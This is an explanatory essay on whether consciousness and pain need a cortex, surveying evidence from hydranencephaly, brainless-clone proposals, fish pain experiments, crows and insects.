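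### Why do adults who lose their cortex become vegetative?

Massive damage to both sides of an adult's cortex usually leads to a vegetative state, as the cortical account predicts. This is probably the best clinical evidence for that account. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* adds that damage to different parts of the cortex can lead to the same lack of responses, which suggests that consciousness depends on the cortex working as a whole. Supporters of the cortical account then have to explain the children's apparent consciousness by appealing to surviving or reorganised cortex, or deny that the children feel anything.

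Merker instead attributes the adults' condition to the way losing the cortex disrupts the brainstem, as in Sprague's cats. In hydranencephaly, the brainstem never adapts to input from the cortex. Aleman and Merker suggest that this may be why it can support consciousness without the cortex.

Two parts of Merker's case are in tension. He cites animals that recovered after losing their cortex as adults to show that the children's abilities don't depend on early reorganisation. But he explains vegetative adults by saying that a brainstem that has matured with a cortex can't compensate for its loss. This leaves open why adult rats recover when adult people don't.

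Merker could answer that human brainstems depend more on the cortex than rat brainstems do. This is plausible, and *Life without Cortex* concludes that rodents use their cortex in a fundamentally different way from primates. But it would make the rats weaker evidence about people, and so make his reply to the reorganisation objection much weaker. He could also point out that surgeons remove a rat's cortex cleanly, whereas a head injury or lack of oxygen may damage the thalamus and brainstem as well. That answer keeps the rats relevant. It also predicts that people whose brainstem and thalamus escaped damage should recover some responsiveness, though few patients are likely to have such limited injuries.

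### Pain relief and the vegetative diagnosis

Merker reports that medical staff are sometimes surprised when parents of children without a cortex ask for pain relief or an anaesthetic for their crying child. He compares this with how newborn babies were treated only a few decades earlier. As more of these children survive past the age of five, anaesthetists are more likely to meet them. Anaesthetic drugs carry extra risks for such fragile patients, so the choice of drug and dose matters. But doubt about whether a child without a cortex can feel pain is a poor reason to leave out pain relief, because a child who can feel the procedure would suffer greatly without it.

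*Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state*, published in 1994 by a task force of several medical societies, lists severe malformations of the nervous system present at birth among the causes of the condition. Merker says the task force gave hydranencephaly as an example. He objects that doctors have diagnosed children as vegetative from their scans, when they should examine what the child does.

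Labeling a child vegetative can also make the child less responsive. Aleman and Merker contrast the children in their survey with a woman with hydranencephaly who lived in an institution and seemed vegetative. They suspect that children need constant affection and stimulation to develop the responses their families describe. Staff who assume a child is unaware may not provide these, and the child's passivity will then seem to confirm the diagnosis. But the children who get devoted care at home may already have been less disabled, so the comparison doesn't prove that care explains their responses. Andersson treats the children's care as a matter of human rights.

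### Growing bodies without a brain

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the start-up R3 Bio had pitched brainless human clones. According to Silicon Canals, the plan was to grow cloned bodies without functioning brains as a source of replacement organs. The report cited a 2023 letter about "body replacement cloning" that the company's founder, John Schloendorn, had signed, and a talk he gave in Boston called "Full Body Replacement". Futurism's *Meat Space* adds that an old or ill person might eventually have their brain transplanted into such a body.

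R3 Bio categorically denies this. It publicly describes its work as developing "organ sacks" from animals, which would have the usual organs but no brain and would feel nothing. In a statement quoted by Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026), the company says it works with microscopic structures in cell culture, not with live primates. Improbable Research points out that in it the company doesn't say whether the news coverage was accurate.

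Both accounts agree that a "brainless" body would feel nothing if it had no brain at all. But a living body needs something to control its breathing and circulation, which the lower brainstem normally does. The simplest way to keep the body alive might be to prevent only the cortex from growing, which would leave it much like a child with hydranencephaly. Surgeons could then take its organs without hurting it if the cortical account is right, but it might feel the operation if the subcortical account is right. If Merker's theory is right, a body with a medulla and pons but no midbrain or hypothalamus would also feel nothing, though nobody has shown that such a body could grow to full size.

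## Does lacking a cortex mean that fish feel no pain?

Fish never have a cortex, unlike rats that lose theirs to surgery or children with hydranencephaly, who lose theirs before birth. Fish have a midbrain, a hypothalamus and a small forebrain. The upper part of the forebrain, the pallium, lacks the six-layered tissue that covers most of a mammal's brain. If experience requires that tissue, or something that serves the same function, a trout on a hook may feel nothing, even if it struggles.

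The neuroscientists James Rose and Brian Key are the best-known defenders of the conclusion that fish feel no pain. They distinguish pain from nociception, which is the detection of harmful stimuli by specialised nerve cells and the nervous activity that follows. Pain is an experience, but nociception can occur without any experience. For example, people with a completely severed spinal cord still pull a leg away when something harms the foot, even though they feel nothing there. Fish clearly have nociception, so the dispute is about whether they also feel pain.

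### Key's argument

Key (2014), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, credits Rose with outlining the case in 2002. Rose said that behaviour doesn't prove experience and that people need the cortex to be aware of any sensation. Fish have neither a cortex nor an evolutionary counterpart to it, so he concluded that they can't feel pain or fear. Key tried to specify which features of the cortex matter. *Why fish do not feel pain* (Key, 2016) bases the argument on a general principle, that structure determines function. The whole argument is roughly this:

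1. People can feel pain only because their cortex contains certain kinds of circuit.
2. Structure determines function, so any other vertebrate that feels pain must have circuits of the same kinds, or close equivalents.
3. Fish have neither.
4. Therefore fish don't feel pain.

Key supports the principle with examples that hold from fish to humans. Smell depends on small clusters of connections in the olfactory bulbs, turning towards a visual target depends on the layered roof of the midbrain, and locomotion depends on rhythm-generating circuits in the spinal cord. He expects pain to depend on particular neural structures in the same way.

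| Feature of the cortex | What Key thinks it contributes | What he finds in the fish pallium |
|---|---|---|
| Many specialised areas with two-way connections | Separates different kinds of information, then binds them into one experience | Five broad regions, with visual signals spread diffusely |
| Maps of the body and the visual field | Keep signals from different places and of different kinds apart | No set of connected maps |
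| Layers | Guide incoming fibres to the right cells | None |
| Columns of cells running through the layers | Sharpen signals and pass them forwards and back | No evidence of them |

The smallest columns contain 80 to 100 neurons and are 30 to 50 thousandths of a millimetre wide. In monkeys doing a learned task, signals pass from the middle layer to the upper layers and down to a deep layer, then back up. Key thinks the function of the cortex depends on its ability to switch quickly between these two directions.

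Key argues that pain requires all this neural machinery because pain has distinct qualities. A burn feels different from a pinprick, and both feel different from a touch. In people, heat and pinpricks activate different parts of the insula and of the secondary somatosensory cortex. Key argues that the fish pallium can't separate signals finely enough to produce a distinct feeling for each sense. He bases the requirement for two-way connections mainly on the magnetic-pulse experiments that link visual awareness to feedback.

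These features help explain how people tell one sensation from another, but an animal may not need fine distinctions to suffer. If a fish had only one crude kind of pain, the same for a burn and a cut, it would still be in pain.

Key's 2016 article drew more than 40 published responses, most of them from researchers who disagreed with at least one of the steps.

### Human pain after damage to the cortex

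Devor, whose anaesthesia experiments found an off switch in the rat brainstem, thinks Key misdescribes the human evidence. Brain scans show that signals relevant to pain reach the cortex, but not that the cortex produces the experience. The effects of damage and stimulation are more informative. People who lose the primary and secondary somatosensory cortex can still feel pain, both spontaneously and in response to a stimulus, though it may be stronger or weaker than before. Stimulating the cortical areas associated with pain rarely causes pain, and epileptic seizures almost never begin with it.

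Unlike pain, vision, hearing, smell and touch change strikingly and reliably when the relevant cortex is damaged or activated. For example, a current applied to V1 makes someone see a spot of light. If the cortex produced pain in the same way, we would expect surgeons to cause pain easily by stimulating it. Key does cite evidence, from stimulating particular spots in the human insula, that the insula helps people tell sensations apart, but an area can help shape a feeling without being essential to it.

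Shriver (2016), in *Cortex necessary for pain — but not in sense that matters*, distinguishes two ways a cortical area could be necessary for pain. It might be necessary at a particular moment, so that someone whose insula suddenly stopped working would find pain less unpleasant or not feel it at all. Or it might always be necessary, so that nobody could ever feel pain without it. Shriver accepts that some areas are necessary at particular moments but thinks that none is always necessary, because other parts of the brain can take over given time. Key's argument about fish works only if some cortical area is always necessary, since a fish has had its whole life, and its ancestors hundreds of millions of years, to do without a cortex.

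Much of their disagreement concerns the insula. Roger and the other patient with damage to it on both sides still felt pain, but Key objects that some of the insula may have survived and that nobody scanned these patients during pain to check whether it was active. Shriver replies with a 2009 study by Starr and colleagues, who scanned patients with damage to the insula on one side while applying a painful stimulus to the opposite side of the body. The patients reported both the sensation and its unpleasantness, although the scans detected no activity in either insula.

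Key can still argue that other cortical areas took over. Scans of Starr's patients support this, showing more activity than usual in the prefrontal and somatosensory cortex. So the human evidence counts strongly against any single cortical area being essential for pain, but much less strongly against the cortex as a whole being essential.

Experiments on rats seem to help Key more. When researchers inject dilute formalin into a rat's paw, the rat shakes and licks the paw and keeps weight off it. Rats still do this after surgeons disconnect the forebrain from the brainstem. Morphine reduces the behaviour in intact rats but not in the operated ones, and it also works when researchers apply it directly to parts of the cortex. Key concludes that the pain, which morphine relieves, must be in the forebrain.

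The experiment shows that licking a paw is poor evidence of pain if the cortical account is right, but it doesn't show where the pain is produced. The forebrain sends signals down to the brainstem, so morphine might act on the forebrain and so quieten brainstem circuits that produce the feeling. Cutting the connections would stop morphine from working in that case too.

### Raw pain and the pain of babies

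Derbyshire (2016), in *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*, agrees with Key that fish don't have pain, but allows that circuits below the cortex might give a fish an immediate, raw "pain". The cortex is clearly necessary only if pain means something that the animal explicitly knows it is feeling.

A raw pain that the fish can't reflect on would still be an experience. It might even be worse in one respect, since the fish couldn't tell itself that the pain would soon be over. Someone who accepts Derbyshire's position can therefore deny that fish have pain as adult humans know it and still think that hooking hurts them.

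In *Why babies do not feel pain*, an ironically titled reply to Key, Helmut Segner warns that inferring function from structure can go wrong. A newborn's cortex is immature, so a strict enough list of cortical requirements for pain would rule it out in babies too. Doctors made this mistake only a few decades ago, when they operated on newborns without adequate anaesthetic, partly because they doubted that such an undeveloped brain could feel pain.

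Key can answer that a newborn has a layered cortex with maps and columns, even if these are unfinished, whereas a fish never develops one. Babies therefore aren't a counterexample to his theory, but they are a reason to apply it cautiously, because doctors who reasoned from anatomy were also confident.

### Can a different structure do the same job?

In *No cortex, no cry*, Dinets (2016) argues against the principle that structure determines function with examples from other organs. Crickets hear without eardrums like ours, birds eat solid food without teeth, and fish move without legs. In mammals the cortex is also essential for learning, attention and perception, so if a function needed the same structure in every animal, fish couldn't learn, pay attention or perceive either.

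The comparison with legs is unfair to Key, who allows "functionally analogous counterparts" and restricts his principle to vertebrates. But once he allows counterparts, missing cortical layers alone can't show that fish feel no pain. He has to show that no part of a fish's brain does the relevant processing. Sneddon and Leach challenge him on birds, which he thinks can feel pain although their brains are built very differently from ours. Key responds that regions of the bird pallium act like cortical layers. That may be so, but it means he judges birds by how their circuits work, so he can't rule out pain in fish on anatomy alone.

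Dinets also objects to Key's claim that a fish couldn't tell which part of its body hurt. Groupers open their mouths for smaller fish to pick parasites off their gums, and pet catfish roll over to have their bellies scratched. Fish can evidently locate a touch, though they might do so without feeling it.

Dinets ends by applying Key's reasoning to nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect harm. Dinets argues that nociceptors exist to signal pain and fish have them, so fish must feel pain. This works better as a parody of Key than as an argument, since a nociceptor can trigger a reflex without causing any felt pain. But it does show how much the conclusion depends on which structure one chooses to look for.

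### The pallium and the tectum

The pallium and the tectum are the two parts of the fish brain that might do what the cortex does in mammals. Researchers still dispute which part of the pallium, if any, corresponds to the mammalian cortex. The tectum is the roof of the midbrain, called the superior colliculus in mammals. Woodruff (2018), in *Sentience in fishes*, argues that the brains of teleosts, the group that includes most living fish, are complex enough to give them experiences of their bodies and surroundings. Earlier theories of this kind concentrated on the tectum, and Woodruff extends them to the pallium.

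In *Fish consciousness*, Gamez (2018) summarises the similarities that Woodruff relies on. Fish brains combine sensation with movement, send signals back to earlier stages of processing, synchronise the activity of their neurons, and support attention and emotion. Fish can also learn by imitation and work out that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

Gamez doesn't think this proves that fish are conscious, because nobody knows which features of the human brain matter. Earlier researchers may have confused the features needed to have an experience with those needed to report it. Gutfreund similarly objects that Woodruff's conclusion depends entirely on a short list of "requirements for consciousness" that no experiment could refute. Both criticisms also apply to Key's list. He chose different requirements, but he can't test whether an animal that lacks them has any experience. Gamez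 recommends suspending judgement and, in the meantime, treating fish as we treat other sentient animals.

On the subcortical account, the tectum is the better candidate for producing pain in fish, because it is part of the midbrain system that Merker thinks produces experience. Key accepts that some fish have some of the structures he requires, such as layers, maps and column-like modules, in the midbrain or hindbrain. He still rules these regions out, arguing that they lack the local and long-range two-way connections that bind information together. He adds that the tectum has kept much the same role in orienting across fish, frogs, birds and mammals, and that it would be odd if it also contained hidden pain circuits in fish.

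Recordings from zebrafish weaken the argument from binding. In their 2026 commentary *Multisensory horizon*, Tony Cheng and Philip Tseng describe recordings in which the tectum and a neighbouring midbrain region responded to both sights and sounds, and each sense changed the response to the other. This shows that signals come together in the tectum, though this kind of integration isn't the feedback between specialised areas that Key has in mind, and it may well be unconscious. The argument from orienting depends on the assumption that orienting and feeling are separate jobs, which Merker denies.

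Key also cites experiments in which surgeons removed the forebrains of fish. Goldfish without a forebrain still flee an electric shock as fast as they did before the surgery, and fish without a forebrain escape from a net as nimbly as intact fish. Key infers that fleeing is a reflex and is not evidence about pain.

This inference works against anyone who thinks fish feel pain in the pallium and cites their fleeing as evidence, but not against the subcortical account, because the surgeons left the midbrain intact. If fish feel pain there, a goldfish without a forebrain would still be in pain when it fled. Key mentions fish that could still startle after losing the tectum, but he has already said, correctly, that simple reflexes aren't evidence of pain. So their startling doesn't show that they still felt pain, or that the tectum plays no part in pain.

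In a later reply to his critics, Key argued that the burden of proof lies with those who propose that fish feel pain. The reply's title compares their claim to a "celestial teapot", Bertrand Russell's example of something we shouldn't believe even though nobody can disprove it. The comparison isn't close, because we have no reason to expect a teapot in orbit, whereas fish are vertebrates with nociceptors, a midbrain much like ours and behaviour that we would take as a sign of pain in a mammal.

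### Trout with sore lips

The modern experiments on fish pain began with rainbow trout. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle recorded from the nerve that serves the trout's face. They found 58 receptors, of which 22 behaved like nociceptors, responding to pressure and to temperatures above 40°C. Eighteen of the 22 also responded to acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. Researchers have since found nociceptors in several other species, including goldfish, zebrafish and Atlantic salmon.

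The team then injected acetic acid or bee venom into the lips of other trout. These fish breathed faster, and some rocked from side to side or rubbed their lips on the gravel. They took roughly three hours to start eating again, compared with about 80 minutes for trout that had been handled or injected with salt water. A brief reflex such as pulling away can't easily explain a loss of appetite that lasts for hours.

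In another experiment, the researchers lowered an unfamiliar object into the tank. Trout normally avoid such objects, but trout with acid in their lips paid it much less attention. When the fish also received morphine, they avoided the object again. If morphine had only made them sluggish, they should have reacted less. The acid seems to have taken up some limited capacity that the fish needed for dealing with danger, much as pain distracts people, and morphine freed that capacity.

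Several other studies have found that painkillers reduce the responses of fish to harm. *Do opioids provide adequate analgesia for surgical coeliotomy in teleost fish?* reviews some of them:

- Goldfish swam in an agitated way after an electric shock, and morphine stopped this.
- Trout moved their fins and tails when shocked on the face. The more morphine they had received, the less they moved.
- Very salty water on the eye changed how zebrafish swam. Morphine prevented the change, but not when the fish also received naloxone, which blocks opioid drugs.

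The naloxone result shows that morphine worked through the same kind of receptor as in people, but not that the fish felt any relief. Key points out that painkillers can act at several levels of the nervous system, including the spinal cord, so morphine might block the signal before it reaches any part of the brain that could produce a feeling of pain.

Another kind of experiment tests whether fish will give something up to get a painkiller. Zebrafish prefer a chamber with plants and other things to explore over a bare one. Sneddon reported that zebrafish injected with acid moved to the bare chamber if its water contained lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. Those injected with salt water stayed where they were, so the drug itself wasn't the attraction. This control matters because healthy zebrafish learn to prefer places where they have received cocaine or morphine.

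Fish also learn to avoid places where something harmful has happened to them. Shriver gives this avoidance particular weight because it is one of the best measures of pain in mammals. Rats with damage to the insula or the anterior cingulate cortex still react to a painful stimulus, but they stop avoiding the place where it happened. People with similar damage may say that they feel pain but no longer mind it. These cortical areas therefore seem to make pain unpleasant in mammals. Fish lack them, so some other part of the fish brain must produce the same avoidance. Shriver concludes that this part probably produces the unpleasantness too, unless conscious pain makes no difference to what animals do.

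That conclusion is reasonable but uncertain. Even when a rat's spinal cord is cut off from the brain, it can learn to hold a leg in the position that reduces shocks, so learning to avoid harm may not require consciousness in fish or in rats. Shriver's argument is strongest against someone like Key, who accepts avoidance learning as evidence that rats feel pain. Anyone who accepts that evidence for rats needs a reason to reject it for fish that doesn't already assume fish feel no pain.

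### Reflexes and failed replications

Key's reason is that rats need the forebrain for avoidance learning and fish mostly don't. Rats whose forebrain has been disconnected can't learn to avoid a shock. Many fish without a forebrain still can if a light warns them of the shock, though they learn more slowly. Key says the fish are attaching a reflex to a new signal, whereas rats plan a more complicated escape. He also points out that rats try to escape cold at about 16°C, but brainstem reflexes such as licking a paw begin only below 5°C, which suggests that the forebrain detects the danger before the cold does any damage.

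Researchers could look for the same gap in fish. If a fish left a place at a temperature well short of the one that triggers its reflexes, Key would have less reason to call its behaviour reflexive, though he could still say that the fish was acting on unconscious information.

Key's most direct behavioural evidence concerns fins. They are among the most sensitive parts of a fish's body, and he argues that a fish in pain should protect an injured fin. But fish that have lost part or all of their tail fin can still swim continuously against a current, and fish with fin rot eat and swim normally. This is evidence against the idea that fish always feel their injuries. However, a fish can't limp or lie down, and one that stopped swimming in a current would be swept away. Trout with acid in their lips did change their behaviour. They didn't eat for hours, as we might expect of an animal with a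 sore mouth.

The sceptics also question whether the results are reliable. In 2008, Newby and Stevens repeated the lip test with stronger acid and didn't see the rocking or the loss of appetite. Sneddon blamed their methods and suggested that acid of that strength might have destroyed the nociceptors. The stress of being caught and handled may also hide a fish's reaction. A South American fish called the piauçu becomes more active after an injection of formaldehyde, but being held still or smelling a chemical that injured fish release can suppress this response. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol aren't a good substitute for behavioural evidence because, as Key notes, they don't reliably rise with the strength of the stimulus.

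In 2024 Diggles and colleagues, a group that includes Key, Rose and Derbyshire, published ten reasons to be sceptical about pain in fish. They want governments to base welfare rules on properly validated measures, whatever fish turn out to feel. Recent reviews mostly favour the view that fish feel pain. *Advancing Zebrafish (Danio rerio) Welfare Using Immersion Analgesics* says that multiple studies have confirmed that fish can experience pain, which overstates the evidence. *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)* quotes a more careful judgement by the European Food Safety Authority, that some species have brain structures "potentially capable of experiencing pain and fear". *Fish welfare in a changing world* describes the evidence for fish pain as solid and growing, although some of the scientists who wrote it are strongly sceptical and others fully accept that fish feel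 pain.

The trout experiments make it hard to believe that a fish's response to injury is only a set of reflexes. But how strongly they support the claim that fish feel pain depends on whether one thinks a brain without a cortex could feel anything, so they can't by themselves refute someone who is sure it couldn't.

### Does seeing a short way make vision unconscious?

The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and Michel, the philosopher who doubts that most animal abilities show consciousness, have made a newer case against consciousness in fish that doesn't rely on their lack of a cortex. They argue that conscious vision is too slow to be much use to an animal that can't see far.

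Fleming and Michel base their estimate of the speed of consciousness on experiments in which a later event changes how people see an earlier one. In one, volunteers watch a rapid stream of paired vertical lines. In the first pair, one line is slightly to the left or right of the other, and people can tell which about 75% of the time. If a pair with the opposite shift appears up to 450 milliseconds later, they can only guess. Fleming and Michel infer that the first shift hadn't yet become conscious, because otherwise the later pair would have come too late to erase it. People might instead see the shift and forget it before they can report it, but they are paying full attention and looking for nothing else.

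People can react to what they see much faster than this, so fast reactions must use unconscious vision. Fleming and Michel think conscious vision is for planning. It gives the brain a stable picture of the world to use in working out what would happen on different routes. The brain needs a way to tell that picture apart from the possibilities it is imagining, and to decide when it has looked long enough. In their view, consciousness arises from the system that does this.

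Planning takes time, and an animal has time only if it sees danger from a distance. Water makes this difficult because it scatters and absorbs light. The fraction of a beam that remains after a distance x is

e^(−x/L)

where L is the distance over which the beam loses 63% of its light. In clear ocean water L can be 24 metres, but in coastal or fresh water it is between 2 and 7 metres. In air it is more than 25,000 metres. If L is 5 metres, only about 5% of a beam is left after 15 metres. In air, the same distance removes less than a thousandth.

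Fleming and Michel say that a fish often notices a predator only when it is one or two body lengths away. Suppose a 20-centimetre fish spots a predator 40 centimetres away, approaching at 2 metres a second. The fish has 0.2 seconds to react, and conscious vision would be too slow to help. They conclude that most aquatic animals probably don't see consciously, and that conscious vision evolved after vertebrates moved onto land, about 400 million years ago. They allow for exceptions among animals in cluttered places such as coral reefs and tide pools, where planning may help even at short range.

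The result depends heavily on the distance. If the fish in the example saw the predator at 2 metres, it would have a full second to respond. Allen, in *Fish see further than you might think*, argues that fish notice the things that matter to them far enough away for slow conscious vision to help. Jablonka and Englander, in *Conscious vision in fish*, base their reply on research into fish cognition and evolution. They think most fish probably see consciously, and that conscious vision evolved well before vertebrates left the water. Their theory ties the evolution of consciousness to learning, which doesn't require seeing far.

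Browning and Veit (2026), in *Evolution, time, and the observer*, accept that conscious vision is too slow for dodging a predator but point out that fish also move between feeding places, look for shelter and deal with other fish, none of which has to happen in a fifth of a second. Sharks that stalk their prey have time to watch it. Fish also have senses that reach further than sight. Many hear well, and sound travels a long way in water. Others detect smells, electric fields or the movement of water, which they sense with a row of sensors along the body called the lateral line. If a long sensory range is what makes consciousness useful, hearing could have provided that range long before any vertebrate lived on land.

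These are good objections. An animal that doesn't need conscious vision may also still have it, because a trait can arise for one reason and persist for another. Michel's own warning against inferring consciousness from useful abilities applies here too, although GY's trouble with overriding an automatic response is some evidence that this ability is linked to conscious vision.

Fleming and Michel predict that a fish integrates what it sees over a much shorter time than a person does, so a late event shouldn't change how it responds to an early one. Nobody has yet found a way to test this on fish. In *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations*, Mazor worries that when theories are hard to test and have large moral consequences, researchers may end up justifying what society already does. This concern applies to any theory that denies experience to animals people eat in enormous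 numbers, but it doesn't show that such a theory is false.

Even if Fleming and Michel are right about vision, their argument doesn't settle whether fish feel pain. Pain has no range as sight does, since the injury is already in the body. They suggest two ways to extend their account. One is that if planning evolves only in animals that can sense distant things, animals that sense only nearby things may have no experience at all. The other is that consciousness might arise separately for different senses, as it seems to in people with blindsight. In that case, a fish could feel pain without consciously seeing anything.

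## Where does each account draw the line among other animals?

Key denies that fish feel pain but accepts that birds can, although birds have no six-layered cortex either. Many researchers now think birds are conscious, which challenges the cortical account. To include birds, its defenders have to accept a brain part that does what a cortex does in place of a cortex itself, and they then have to specify what that function is.

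### Two crows and a grey square

The best-known evidence about birds comes from Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, who trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a faint grey square. Wagener and Nieder, in *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, describe the procedure in detail. The crow sat in a dark chamber and held its head still in front of a screen. In half of the trials the square appeared for 0.3 seconds, and in the other half the screen stayed black. The researchers adjusted the brightness for each bird so that it detected the two faintest squares only about half the time. After a delay of 2.5 seconds, a coloured cue appeared, and the correct response depended on its colour:

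| | Red cue | Blue cue |
|---|---|---|
| There was a grey square | Move the head | Keep still |
| There was no grey square | Keep still | Move the head |

The crows couldn't prepare a movement during the delay, because they didn't know which colour would come. Between them they completed about 41,000 trials.

The researchers recorded from the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a part of the bird's pallium that does many of the jobs of the prefrontal cortex in mammals. *The conscious crow* (Güntürkün, 2021) reports that 262 of the 488 recorded neurons responded selectively during the task. Some of these fired when the square appeared, and their activity mostly followed its brightness. Others fired mainly during the delay, and their activity followed what the crow went on to report. When squares were equally faint, this activity differed depending on whether the crow reported seeing one. It also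 predicted when the crow would report a square that wasn't there.

When Wagener and Nieder reanalysed the data, they found "no" neurons, which became more active when the crow reported seeing nothing. Among the neurons with enough trials for one analysis, 41 were "no" neurons and 21 were "yes" neurons. They interpret the "no" neurons as encoding an experience of absence. But the crow had to remember for 2.5 seconds that the screen was blank, and it would need some signal for this whether or not it experienced anything.

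Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, makes a broader version of this objection. The crows decided whether a square had been there, and the neurons reflected that decision. Other researchers had already found such neurons without claiming they were signs of consciousness, and one of Gutfreund's examples is a study of the superior colliculus in macaques. This is a problem for anyone who uses the crows to defend a cortical account, because if neurons that predict a decision are a marker of consciousness, the colliculus has the marker too. However, the monkeys' cortex may have sent the signal down to the colliculus.

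Gutfreund concludes that science can't establish consciousness in any animal, and makes the same criticism of an experiment on macaques. Most researchers wouldn't go that far, but it is fair to treat crows and monkeys alike. The crow's task was also harder than simple detection, because the bird had to remember what it had seen and then apply an arbitrary rule. GY, the blindsight patient, could indicate the direction of things he denied seeing, but failed when he had to give the opposite answer. The crows' performance therefore looks more like conscious sight than blindsight, though the two tasks differ and nobody has tested a crow with blindsight on the memory task.

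### What birds have instead of a cortex

In 2020 Stacho and colleagues used polarised light to map the direction of nerve fibres in the bird's pallium, which anatomists had long described as a set of clusters with no layers. They found layers and columns in the areas that process the senses, but not in the NCL. In *Conscious birds*, Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025) suggest that this is because signals from the eye arrive as a map, and a flat sheet of tissue can keep the points of the map in order. A stack of such sheets can then analyse the edges, brightness and colour at each point. On this view, layers help a brain process a picture, but it may not need them to be conscious of the picture.

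This argument works only if the NCL helps produce the crow's experience. A defender of the cortical account could say that the experience arises in the layered sensory areas and that the NCL only uses it to choose a response. Supporters of recurrent processing theory make a similar claim about the prefrontal cortex in people. So the crow experiment doesn't show that a brain can be conscious without anything like a cortex, and Güntürkün accepts that the discovery of layers makes that conclusion harder to defend.

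The origin of these circuits also affects what we can infer about reptiles. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and today's reptiles descend from it too. If birds and mammals inherited the circuits for experience from this ancestor, reptiles probably did too. If the two groups evolved them separately, we can't infer anything about reptiles, but we do learn that experience can evolve by more than one route.

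Studies of developing brains suggest that at least some of the circuits evolved separately. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña et al., 2025) compared chicks, geckos and mice, and found that neurons with equivalent roles formed at different times and in different parts of the developing brain. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba et al., 2025) reports more mixed results. Chickens share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles. Their excitatory neurons are similar in the hippocampus but have diverged elsewhere in the pallium.

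Birds and mammals seem to have evolved similar sensory circuits partly from cell types they both inherited. Maldarelli and Güntürkün think it is too early to say whether consciousness has one origin or several. On the subcortical account, birds and mammals would both have inherited experience from a much older ancestor with a midbrain, so the history of the pallium wouldn't settle the question.

### Which function of the cortex matters?

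The main cortical theories differ on which animals are conscious. In global workspace theory, consciousness depends on broadcasting information to many parts of the brain at once. The pigeon's pallium has a few densely connected hubs that could do this, the largest of which is the NCL. But Maldarelli and Güntürkün also describe a proposal by Zacks and Jablonka that the forerunner of the hippocampus was the workspace in early vertebrates. If Zacks and Jablonka are right, the theory may include fish, which Key's version of the cortical account excludes.

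Recurrent processing theory holds that consciousness depends on later stages of sensory processing sending signals back to earlier ones. Birds have the necessary connections, but nobody has yet switched off the feedback in a bird to see what changes. Feedback is also common in nervous systems, so supporters of the theory have to explain how much of it is enough for consciousness.

Integrated information theory differs in tying experience to the physical structure of a network rather than to what the network does. Researchers can't in practice calculate phi for a whole brain, so they instead stimulate the brain and measure how complex its response is. They have done this in rats and mice, but not yet in birds. Some supporters also look for a grid-like arrangement of cells, which researchers have found in the mouse cortex but not in a bird's brain. Under this theory, whether birds are conscious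 is still an open question, and the intelligence of crows doesn't settle it.

### The midbrain admits every vertebrate

The question about birds is much easier to answer on the subcortical account. Sharks, frogs, lizards and crows all share the basic plan of the vertebrate midbrain, which is more than 500 million years old. If Merker is right that the midbrain and the structures next to it are enough for experience, all of these animals are conscious. The account therefore includes not only fish but also amphibians and reptiles, which researchers have studied much less.

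There is a little behavioural evidence about reptiles. In *Background to the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, Andrews, Birch and colleagues (2024) say that iguanas weigh competing needs against one another, as rats do, citing an experiment in which young lizards had to choose between warmth and tasty food. They also describe an experiment in which garter snakes smelled scented cotton pads and spent longest on those carrying their own scent with a foreign one added, which suggests that they noticed the change. The trade-off evidence is more relevant to Merker's theory, because recognising one's own scent is closer to self-awareness, which an animal doesn't need in order to have experiences.

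Merker claims that the midbrain is enough for experience, not that it is the only structure that could be, so a conscious insect or octopus wouldn't refute him. But extending his theory to animals without a vertebrate midbrain requires showing that another structure does the same thing.

### Barron and Klein on insects

Andrew Barron, a biologist, and Colin Klein, a philosopher, tried to show this for insects in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (Barron and Klein, 2016). They start from Merker's view that the midbrain produces experience by combining information about the surroundings, the moving body and its needs. They then argue that the insect brain combines the same information. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, match the parts like this:

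| Task | In vertebrates | In insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the moving body in its surroundings | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Learn what things are worth | Parts of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Signal the body's needs | Hypothalamus | Clusters of cells that adjust other cells' activity |
| Settle which action wins | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, where the other signals meet |

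For the first task, an insect has to correct for its own movement, as Merker's simulation does. When a fly turns, it uses a copy of its motor command to cancel the change it expects to see. The central complex also lets an insect keep track of its heading for a while after it loses sight of a landmark. An insect's needs then affect how it treats what it senses. Flies, for example, learn about food only when they are hungry.

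Barron and Klein conclude that insects have the capacity for experience. The relevant brain structures are ancient in both insects and vertebrates but differ greatly between the two groups. Barron and Klein trace the origins of experience to the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago.

The comparison is fairly convincing about what the parts do, but it supports the conclusion about experience only if Merker is right about vertebrates. Key and his colleagues dispute that in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*. They argue that the evidence for the role of the human cortex is strong, and that Merker's case fails in light of experiments such as those that removed the superior colliculus. Merker replied to earlier critics that the rest of the system keeps working without the colliculus, but this makes it less clear which structures an insect would have to match.

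Key and colleagues also object that Barron and Klein present their case as a comparison with the midbrain, although only some of the structures in Merker's theory are in the midbrain. This objection is mostly about labels, since Barron and Klein's argument does include the hypothalamus and basal ganglia.

In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch questions another part of Barron and Klein's evidence, a 2012 study by Långsjö and colleagues of people waking from anaesthesia. Midbrain structures became active as people began to respond, but so did parts of the cortex, including the anterior cingulate. The researchers also counted people as conscious when they opened their eyes on command, and people can sometimes respond to simple commands while unconscious.

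### Can a brain that small afford feelings?

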